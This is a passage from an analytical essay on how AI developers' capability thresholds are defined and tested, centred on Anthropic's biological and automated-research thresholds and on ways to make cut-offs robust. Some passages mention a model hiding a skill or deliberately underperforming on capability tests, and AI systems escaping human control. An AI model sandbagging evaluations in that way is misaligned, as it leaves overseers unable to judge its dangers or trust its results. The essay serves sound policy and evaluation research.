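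Mowshowitz agreed with the decision on CB-2 and thought such a modest improvement was unlikely to have pushed the model over the threshold. But he objected that Anthropic had not explained what higher number would have triggered the threshold, and he doubted that this method would give advance notice of a sudden jump. Anthropic would presumably answer that no single number decides the matter. That describes the process accurately, but it means that an outsider with every figure from the exercise still couldn't work out the decision.

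The wording of the threshold had changed only six months before. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, CB-2 used to concern help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", and since May 2026 it has required a model to substitute for world-leading specialists. Anthropic described this as a clarification, but the practical effect could be larger than that suggests. Thirteen of the 16 participants said they couldn't have finished without the model, which is better evidence that it helped them than that it could substitute for such specialists.

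In this case, the verdict may have had little effect on the safeguards. For models that reach CB-2, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more kinds of biological work. It had already released Opus 5.5 with expanded biological safeguards without finding that the model had reached CB-2. A developer that is unsure whether a model has crossed a threshold can act as if it has, which makes the threshold's exact position less important.

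### A threshold with a number in it

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research looks more precise. It is met if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It is also met if Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate they would without significant help from AI, and at twice the fastest such rate it has seen over at least three generations of models. This second route also requires that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and that a continued trend seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

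The policy defines twice the rate as two years of ordinary progress in one year. In its example, better algorithms and more compute normally multiply the effective scale of training by 9 in a year. Doubling the rate would multiply it by 81 in a year, not 18, because two ordinary years multiply it by 9 twice. Doubling researchers' productivity doesn't count, since it may not double the rate of progress. Anthropic (2026) explains in its history of the policy that an earlier version could have meant doubling either productivity or the rate of progress, and that in April it settled on the rate of progress.

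In August 2026, Anthropic reported publicly that its leading indicators showed an acceleration of less than a factor of 2. The private version of the report was less definite: "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" (quoted in Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR, which had access to both versions, calculated that the private figures implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

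The choices behind such estimates can change them by far more than the difference between 1.97 and 2. METR later used Anthropic's capability index, AECI, to estimate the acceleration. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the result as 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. The first explanation would make Anthropic's recent acceleration look larger than it was.

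The 2 in the policy has a definite meaning only once Anthropic has chosen an index, because the measured rate of progress depends on the index's benchmarks and the spacing of its scale.

Whether the threshold is met can also depend on how much of the acceleration is attributed to AI. METR judged overall that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice the earlier rate, and it guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On those figures, the total rate is 2.0 times the earlier one, but AI alone would have raised it only to 1.8 times. The policy's threshold is a total of 2 with a substantial contribution from automation, so 2.0 would meet the condition on the total rate. But the card for Opus 5.5 refers to the absence of a sustained "AI-attributable 2× acceleration". Read literally, that is a stricter standard, and 1.8 would fall short of it.

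Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, concluded that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Mowshowitz objected strongly to this part of the card, given METR's estimate. On 10 November, in a filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic stated that the company had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the card is about one model and the filing is about where the company's research is going.

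The threshold is meant to bring precautions before the research that speeds up progress is over, but benchmarks show the speedup only afterward. Allowing a decision based on expectations avoids that delay. But an expectation is harder to check than a measurement. The filing didn't name the future models or specify how much acceleration Anthropic expected, or when. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence it found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

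### How precise the frameworks are

In a review for the nonprofit SaferAI, Stelling and colleagues compared 12 company frameworks with how industries such as aviation and nuclear power manage risk. They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best framework on each criterion would have scored 54%.

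Every framework scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, meaning how likely and how severe a harm the company will accept. Many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition. A stated risk tolerance would give critics a standard to judge thresholds against, though it wouldn't make the tests accurate. If Anthropic had stated the largest yearly chance of a catastrophe it would accept, critics could ask whether a feasibility score of 3, or of 6, was compatible with it.

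These scores measure companies' written policies, not their practices, and they depend on the reviewers' judgement and the weights of the 65 criteria. The review came out before Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, but the review's general finding still fits the new version. In it, Anthropic says it can't yet give highly specific detail in advance about which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold.

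Developers have similar thresholds but no common test for them. *EvalSafetyGap* found no set of safety tests that the leading developers applied consistently. The developers differed in the attacks they assumed, the number of attempts they allowed and the judges they used. If one company reports that its model gives novices significant help and another reports that its model does not, the difference may come from the tests.

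### Arguments for and against words

The best argument for verbal thresholds is that they can outlast a bad test. Anthropic's early experience supports this. Its first policy specified placeholder tasks for measuring autonomy, which would take an expert two to eight hours. Within a year, Anthropic replaced them with tasks it considered better, then acknowledged that the policy could be read as requiring an amendment first. METR has since found that models can finish tasks that take a person a working week, so a rule tied to the original tasks would by now apply to every leading model, regardless of how dangerous it was.

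The same review found that some of Anthropic's evaluations had lacked basic techniques for improving a model's performance, such as letting it reason in steps or choosing the best of several answers. If the threshold had been a score on those evaluations, a model might have stayed below it only because of how Anthropic ran the tests. With a verbal threshold, evaluators can reject such a result and ask whether the model would do better with these techniques. They can also consider evidence that nobody planned to collect, such as an unexpected incident.

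The drawback of this freedom is that the developer chooses the test, usually runs it, decides what the result means, and can revise the definition. Even when acting in good faith, a company that wants to release a model has a reason to choose, among defensible judgements, the one that allows release. Anthropic wrote in February that confidently ruling out its earlier threshold for AI research had come to require assessments "more subjective than we would like". It responded by publishing reports on the risk of sabotage by its models, so that less would depend on whether it could rule out the threshold.

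Outside evaluators provide some protection, but they often depend on information from the developer. For its check of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview. It had access for ten business days and ran a small number of tests itself. Because the policy does not say how to weight the 212 scores, evaluators can describe the same model very differently. For the later check of Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) drafted the summary and Anthropic could review and edit it, although METR approved the final text.

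While preparing to sell shares, Anthropic declared in the November filing that it had met its own threshold. This is evidence against the suspicion that a developer will always find that its models fall short. But meeting a threshold commits the company to less than it once did. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic originally promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before the next level. The current policy separates Anthropic's own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow if other developers don't. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

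Vague wording matters more once the law relies on it. GovAI notes that company frameworks have served as a foundation for rules in California, New York and the EU. Under SB 53, a developer can be fined for violating its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues point out that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. A prosecutor trying to show that Anthropic had wrongly placed Mythos 5.2 below CB-2 would first have to establish which results would have put the model above that threshold, and the policy doesn't specify any.

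## When a threshold can be made robust

Even if a policy states exactly which results decide a verdict, those results still depend on other measurement choices, such as weights, prompt formats and harnesses. Suppose the policy also lists the choices it accepts, called the admissible choices. A threshold is robust for a model if the model falls on the same side of the cut-off under every admissible choice. Robustness therefore depends on the model, the cut-off and the set of admissible choices.

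For example, suppose the admissible choices are the setups behind the ARC-AGI-3 scores and the cut-off is 75%. The threshold is robust for Claude Fable 5.2, which passed 75% both with the Standard harness and in its best-scoring setup, but not for GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored below 75% with the Standard harness.

### When every universal prior is admissible

If a policy admits every universal prior, no cut-off on universal intelligence is robust for any deterministic agent. To see this, take any cut-off t strictly between 0 and 1, and choose a positive rational number ε smaller than both t and 1 − t. Let a be the agent's first action. One environment, ρ₁, gives a reward of 1 forever if the first action is a, and 0 forever otherwise. Another, ρ₂, does the opposite. By the mixing lemma of Leike and Hutter,

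ξ₁ = (1 − ε)·ρ₁ + ε·ξ and ξ₂ = (1 − ε)·ρ₂ + ε·ξ

are both universal mixtures if ξ is. The agent scores at least 1 − ε under the first, which is above t, and at most ε under the second, which is below t. With a cut-off of 0.6 and ε = 0.1, the two scores are at least 0.9 and at most 0.1.

This result about cut-offs is an inference from the construction Leike and Hutter used to give AIXI a score near zero. They don't state a result about cut-offs themselves. The inference requires a deterministic agent, because an agent that tossed a coin for its first action would score about 0.5 under both priors.

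The argument doesn't cover restricted sets of priors. On the symmetric machines of Alexander and Hutter, each environment's mirror image cancels any such reward for the first action. The argument also fails if interpreter length is tightly limited. If every admissible machine needs only a 1-bit interpreter to run a chosen machine's programs, a cut-off of 0.3 is robust for an agent that scores 0.8 on the chosen machine, because switching machines can at most halve its score, to 0.4.

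### Score ranges over a set of weights

For an ordinary benchmark, a policy can restrict the weights directly. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) uses the term "weight family" for the set of weightings that users may request when they compare models. Suppose a model scores 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2 on four families of tasks, and the policy allows each family a weight between 0.1 and 0.4. The average is highest when the two best families get 0.4 each:

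0.4 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.70.

Giving the large weights to the two worst families instead produces the lowest average, 0.40. Other admissible weights produce every value in between. A cut-off of 0.6 therefore doesn't settle the model's status, but a cut-off of 0.75 does, because no admissible weighting takes the model that high. This suggests a rule with three verdicts:

- The model is above the threshold if its lowest admissible score reaches the cut-off.
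- It is below the threshold if its highest admissible score falls short of the cut-off.
- Otherwise, it is undecided.

*Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) provides a precedent. It compares image models on natural, specialised and structured images, and draws a triangle in which each point is one way of weighting the three categories. The colour of each point shows which model wins under that weighting, and grey means the top two models are too close to separate statistically.

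A threshold also has to allow for sampling error, which causes grey areas of this kind. If both ends of the range from 0.40 to 0.70 have a standard error of 0.03, and the tester allows two standard errors, the range becomes 0.34 to 0.76, so the tester can't tell whether the score is above or below a cut-off of 0.75 either.

How often the verdict changes depends on how much variation the set allows. *BenchScope* drew 10,000 random weightings of six benchmarks, and the top model changed in 38% of them. The figure was 12% when the weights stayed close to equal and 63% when they were very uneven. But the choice of benchmarks affected the ranking more than the weights did, so a set that varies only the weights leaves out the larger source of uncertainty.

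Some of the tasks that matter may have no scores. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, discuss the same problem in surveys, where some people don't answer. Collecting more answers at the same response rate doesn't solve it, but researchers can still calculate the range of averages that the missing answers allow. The same calculation works for a benchmark. If a model scores 0.7 on tests that cover 80% of the relevant work, and nobody has tested the rest, its overall score is between 0.56 and 0.76, so it may or may not be above a cut-off of 0.6. If experts can defend the assumption that it would score between 0.4 and 0.8 on the untested work, the range shrinks to between 0.64 and 0.72. The model is then above the cut-off, but this conclusion is only as credible as the experts' assumption.

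Adding more tests to the admissible set creates the opposite problem. The range from lowest to highest can widen but not narrow, leaving the verdict undecided for more models. Neuhof and Benjamini found this in simulations of model rankings. The full range of ranks across tasks grew with each added task, but the range without the extremes stayed about the same. A policy could likewise require the same verdict under 90% of admissible choices instead of all, but it would then need a way to count the choices, which amounts to weighting them.

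### What to do with an undecided model

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is a real case where a three-way rule would have given an undecided verdict. METR's estimates of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on the analysis, so with a cut-off of 2, the measurements alone could not establish whether the acceleration was above or below it.

If a policy requires the same action for undecided models as for those above the threshold, only the best admissible score matters. If it treats undecided models like those below, only the worst admissible score matters. The "undecided" verdict is more useful if it has its own consequence, such as further testing, release to a small group of users or temporary safeguards. Further testing should focus on the choice that keeps the model undecided. In the four-family example, more questions of the same kind would do little, so the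 evaluators should study how much weight the two strongest families deserve.

If nobody can defend probabilities for the possible verdicts, a decision-maker can still compare how bad each mistake would be. Dominitz and Manski favour minimax regret, a rule for choosing the action with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is the shortfall from the best available action. Suppose releasing a dangerous model does 100 units of harm, and withholding a safe one loses 1 unit of benefit. The worst-case regret is then 100 for release and 1 for withholding, so under this rule the developer withholds the model. If the developer can instead release it to a share d of users, with harms and benefits proportional to d, the regret is 100d if the model is dangerous and 1 − d if it is safe. The larger of the two is smallest when d is 1/101, so the developer releases the model to about 1% of users.

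Withholding a model can have downsides beyond the lost benefits. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out that developers may keep finding better algorithms that a limit prevents them from using. If the limit is then relaxed, or one company breaks it, capabilities could jump. They still support slowing down, because they expect the benefit of extra time to outweigh this risk.

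### Six remedies

Policymakers have several ways to reduce the number of undecided models or limit the damage from a wrong verdict, but none removes every measurement choice.

| Remedy | Choice it removes | Choice it leaves | Main source of false alarms | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derive the test from a specified harm | Weights, and often the aggregation rule | The scenario and its estimates | Pessimistic estimates | Argue for low estimates |
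| Trigger on any one dangerous family | Weights between families | How to divide and test the families | Chance results in one of many families | Underperform in that family |
| Take the best result over formats and scaffolds | A single format or scaffold | Which setups to allow, and how long to search | Lucky runs and setups that do part of the task | Search less thoroughly |
| Add a safety margin | Small differences near the cut-off | The size of the margin | Harmless models inside the margin | Aim just below the new trigger |
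| Combine several unlike measures | Reliance on one measure | How to combine them | Any one faulty measure, if each can trigger alone | Defeat one measure, if all must agree |
| Fix the test early and give it to an outside body | Choices made after seeing results | The test's design and interpretation | A test that no longer tracks the danger | Train around a known test |

### Deriving the test from a harm

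Most AI policies use capability as a proxy for risk, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) observes, instead of stating how likely and how severe a harm may be. Starting from the harm gives reasons for the weights. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, estimate the expected harm from each route to an attack as

expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success.

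They add up the routes, subtract the harm that would occur without AI, and adjust for how widely the developer releases the model. A route counts for more if people attempt it more often or if success causes more damage. The number of test questions about it doesn't affect the total.

The harm can also determine how to combine scores. Suppose a model has a 0.9 chance of completing one step of an attack and a 0.2 chance of completing another. If the attack needs both steps, and 0.2 is the chance of completing the second after completing the first, the chance of success is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. If either step is enough and the two are independent, the chance is 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.92. The average, 0.55, is not the chance of success in either case.

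Anterola and colleagues' cyberattack model gives a robust result for public access, but its result for restricted access depends on the estimated cost of cybercrime. They estimate that cost at about $500 billion a year, with a plausible range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Over that whole range, public access to an AI model that can complete a full network attack adds more than $1 billion of expected harm a year. To keep the added harm below $1 billion under restricted access, a developer would have to reduce attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of the public level at the central estimate, 7.5% at the low estimate and 0.75% at the high one. A scheme that let through 3% would therefore stay below $1 billion at the low estimate but exceed it at the high one.

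The $1 billion figure comes from California's SB 53, which applies it to a single incident, whereas the model adds up the damage from a year's attacks. Many of the other inputs are the researchers' own estimates. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to set a number. Deriving a threshold from a harm therefore replaces a dispute about weights with disputes about attackers and damage. Those disputes are easier to settle with evidence, but a developer could still lobby for the estimates that suit it.

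### Triggering on one dangerous skill

If one skill is dangerous by itself, a policy can set a separate cut-off for it. With a cut-off of 0.8 for each family, the model that scores 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2 triggers action however the families are weighted, and so does a model whose only strength is hacking.

Separate cut-offs also prevent a kind of gaming that averages allow. With equal weights, the example model averages 0.55. To get below a cut-off of 0.5, its developer could lower the second score from 0.7 to 0.45, which brings the average to about 0.49. If the unchanged 0.9 is for hacking, the model is just as dangerous as before. With separate cut-offs, the developer would have to lower the hacking score itself or make the model hide the skill during the test.

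False alarms become more likely as the number of families increases. If a harmless model has a 5% chance of crossing each cut-off by luck, and the results are independent, it has a 40% chance of crossing at least one of ten. Keeping the overall chance at 5% requires a false-alarm rate of about 0.5% per family, which calls for longer tests or higher cut-offs.

Someone must also decide where one family ends and another begins. Anterola and colleagues separate finding software vulnerabilities from exploiting them because models improve at these two skills at different rates. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploitation, but its advantage at finding vulnerabilities was less clear. A single hacking score would average the two and hide this difference. But if an attack needs several skills together, a high score on only one of them may trigger action too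 early.

### Taking the best result

A poor setup can hide a dangerous ability. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites METR's finding that, on some agent tasks, changing how a model's abilities were drawn out affected results much more than changing the model version. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) notes that a published score reflects both the model's ability and what its scaffold lets it do. Taking the best result from many setups reduces the risk of missing a dangerous ability.

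The method is better at showing that a model is above a threshold than below it, because failures may only mean that nobody has found the right setup. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested one simple scaffold with larger token budgets, so it presents its results as a lower bound on what more elaborate methods could achieve. In the network attack test that Anterola and colleagues use, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. Testers who report that a model is below a threshold should therefore state the token budget and how hard they searched for a better setup.

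Human help can make the search more realistic. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) notes that an agent may fail because of obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, such as a CAPTCHA or a broken website. Testers can clear these by hand in a few long trials, but not across hundreds of tasks. Whether they should also help when a model refuses depends on the threat, since someone who stole the model might be able to remove its refusals.

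The best of several results can be too high because of luck, while testing one model once gives an underestimate. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) corrects for both errors. A policy can make a similar correction by requiring that the best setup be retested on new tasks. The developer shouldn't be the only one searching for that setup, because it benefits if the search fails.

### Adding a margin

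A margin lowers the score at which a policy requires action. Manufacturers face a similar decision when they approve a production process based on a sample of parts, and *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval* (2026) shows that mistakes are most likely when the true quality is close to the cut-off. Suppose an AI test has a standard error of 0.05 and the cut-off is 0.5. A model whose true score is 0.52 will score below the cut-off about 34% of the time. If the policy lowers the trigger to 0.4, this model will score below it less than 1% of the time, but a model with a true score of 0.42 will now trigger action about 66% of the time.

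A margin can also allow for disagreement about weights, with a similar drawback. In the four-family example, moving from equal weights to the most favourable admissible weights raises the score by 0.15. A model that scores 0.75 on two families and 0 on the others would gain more, rising from 0.375 to 0.6. To catch every model that could reach 0.6 under admissible weights, a tester who uses equal weights would have to set the trigger at 0.375. A model that scores 0.4 on every family would then trigger the policy, even though its score would be 0.4 under any weights.

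The costs of the two possible mistakes can help to set the margin. *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) gives the standard rule for approving a process, which is to accept it only if

chance of failure ≤ cost of false rejection / (cost of false acceptance + cost of false rejection).

If wrongly accepting a process is 100 times as bad as wrongly rejecting one, the limit is about 1%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI safety tests that find no failures. If the ratio is the same and the model is as likely to be unsafe as safe before testing, a regulator needs at least 915 trials to rule out a harm rate of 1 in 100. For a harm rate of 1 in 10,000, it needs 92,097, which is beyond existing practice. Both rules replace an arbitrary margin with an explicit estimate of how bad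 each error is, though people can dispute that estimate too.

A confidence interval doesn't guarantee a useful margin. For the network attack test, Anterola and colleagues propose a trigger when the lower end of an exact interval for the model's success rate is above zero. They want to keep one noisy trial from deciding the verdict, but the lower end is above zero after any success. With one success in ten, the 95% interval starts at about 0.0025, which triggers the rule. A model that succeeds 5% of the time would trigger it in about 40% of ten-trial tests and 92% of fifty-trial tests. The policy must therefore fix the number of trials in advance, as Anterola and colleagues recommend. A single success may be a good reason to act if the attack is severe enough, but the interval doesn't protect against a chance result.

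### Combining unlike measures

Kaplan proposed combining prediction loss with measures of finished models, monitoring and the speed of AI research. These measures are likely to have different faults. For example, suppose three measures each miss a dangerous model 10% of the time and wrongly flag a safe one 10% of the time, and their errors are independent.

| Rule | False alarms | Missed dangerous models |
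|---|---|---|
| Any one measure triggers action | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| At least two must agree | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| All three must agree | 0.1% | 27.1% |

The two-of-three rule depends heavily on the measures failing independently. If a model deliberately performs badly on every capability test, three benchmarks will all give the same wrong result. Training compute would still be high, because it doesn't depend on how the model behaves in a test. A measure like training compute can therefore improve the combination even if it is a poor guide to capability by itself.

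*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) suggests studying thresholds that use both compute and evaluation results. The two measures differ in how well they predict risk and how much they cost, and a combination may do better than either alone. For example, a regulator could use compute to select models for a more expensive test. This would reduce the cost of testing but let through any dangerous model below the compute limit.

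Keeping the measures separate also makes errors easier to find. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends reporting capability, behaviour and governance as separate kinds of evidence instead of merging them into a single safety score. If a regulator averaged them, a good disclosure record could offset a dangerous capability in the score.

### Fixing the test before training

Even a precise rule leaves room for judgement if the developer chooses the harness or the number of trials after seeing results. Fixing these details before training prevents this. An outside body can then keep the test tasks secret and run the test itself. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily create a shared dataset for measuring prediction loss at all the leading companies.

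Fixing a measure doesn't always settle what counts as gaming it. Larsen and colleagues ask what auditors should conclude if a developer changes its tokenizer or trains a model to predict several tokens at once. They suggest letting auditors read the training algorithms and data, and train the model further to bring out hidden capabilities, which requires much more access than giving the model test questions.

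Outside evaluators have started to get more access. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of the company's own risk assessors. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomes such arrangements but warns that they may achieve little if the evaluators lack resources or their findings have little influence on decisions. It proposes that developers make specific safety claims and that evaluators try to confirm or refute them in public reports.

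Independent evaluators can still be unsure how to interpret the evidence. In METR's October assessment of Anthropic, much of the evidence that Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that it is too early to talk of verification while there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. She wants the evidence to be public so that standards can develop. If a test for such risks were fixed now, it could give the same wrong answer every time, even when an independent body ran it.

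A fixed test also needs a procedure for revising it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends that policymakers be able to replace a metric as well as update its cut-off. To prevent anyone from revising the test to get the result they want, the outside body could announce each new version before anyone has tested the next model on it. It could also run the old and new versions together for a time to show whether a changed verdict came from the model or the test.

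### Who chooses the admissible set

A critic can object that this only moves the arbitrary choice from a single weighting to a set of weightings, and that a different set could give a different verdict. Leike and Hutter made the same objection to limits on interpreter length. Dominitz and Manski write that a set that is too small expresses "incredible certitude" (confidence without a credible basis), while one that is too large ignores what people know. They want a realistic set, but concede that words like "realistic" and "credible" are vague.

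People can, however, debate the set of allowed weights in public. The limits of 0.1 and 0.4 mean that no family should get less than a tenth of the total weight or more than two fifths. An expert on cyberattacks could challenge either limit with evidence about how attacks happen. If a verdict holds across the whole range, someone who favours 0.15 for a family and someone who favours 0.35 can both accept it without agreeing on the weight.

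Evaluators can also report how far the set of allowed weights would have to grow before the verdict changed. In the four-family example, equal weights give the model a score of 0.55, below a cut-off of 0.6. That verdict is fragile, because allowing weights from 0.2 to 0.3 is enough to raise the score to 0.6. If the cut-off were 0.75, the policy would have to allow weights from 0.05 to 0.45 before the model could reach it. A critic of that verdict would have to openly defend a much more uneven weighting.

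This works well for models far from the cut-off. For those near it, the verdict still depends on the choice of set, and the people arguing about the set may have an interest in the result. If undecided models face no restrictions, a developer benefits from a wide set, because it makes a verdict of "above" harder to reach. If undecided models face the same restrictions as those above the threshold, the developer benefits from a narrow set that puts its model below. The policy should therefore state what happens to undecided models before anyone argues about the set, and someone other than the developer should make the final choice of set.
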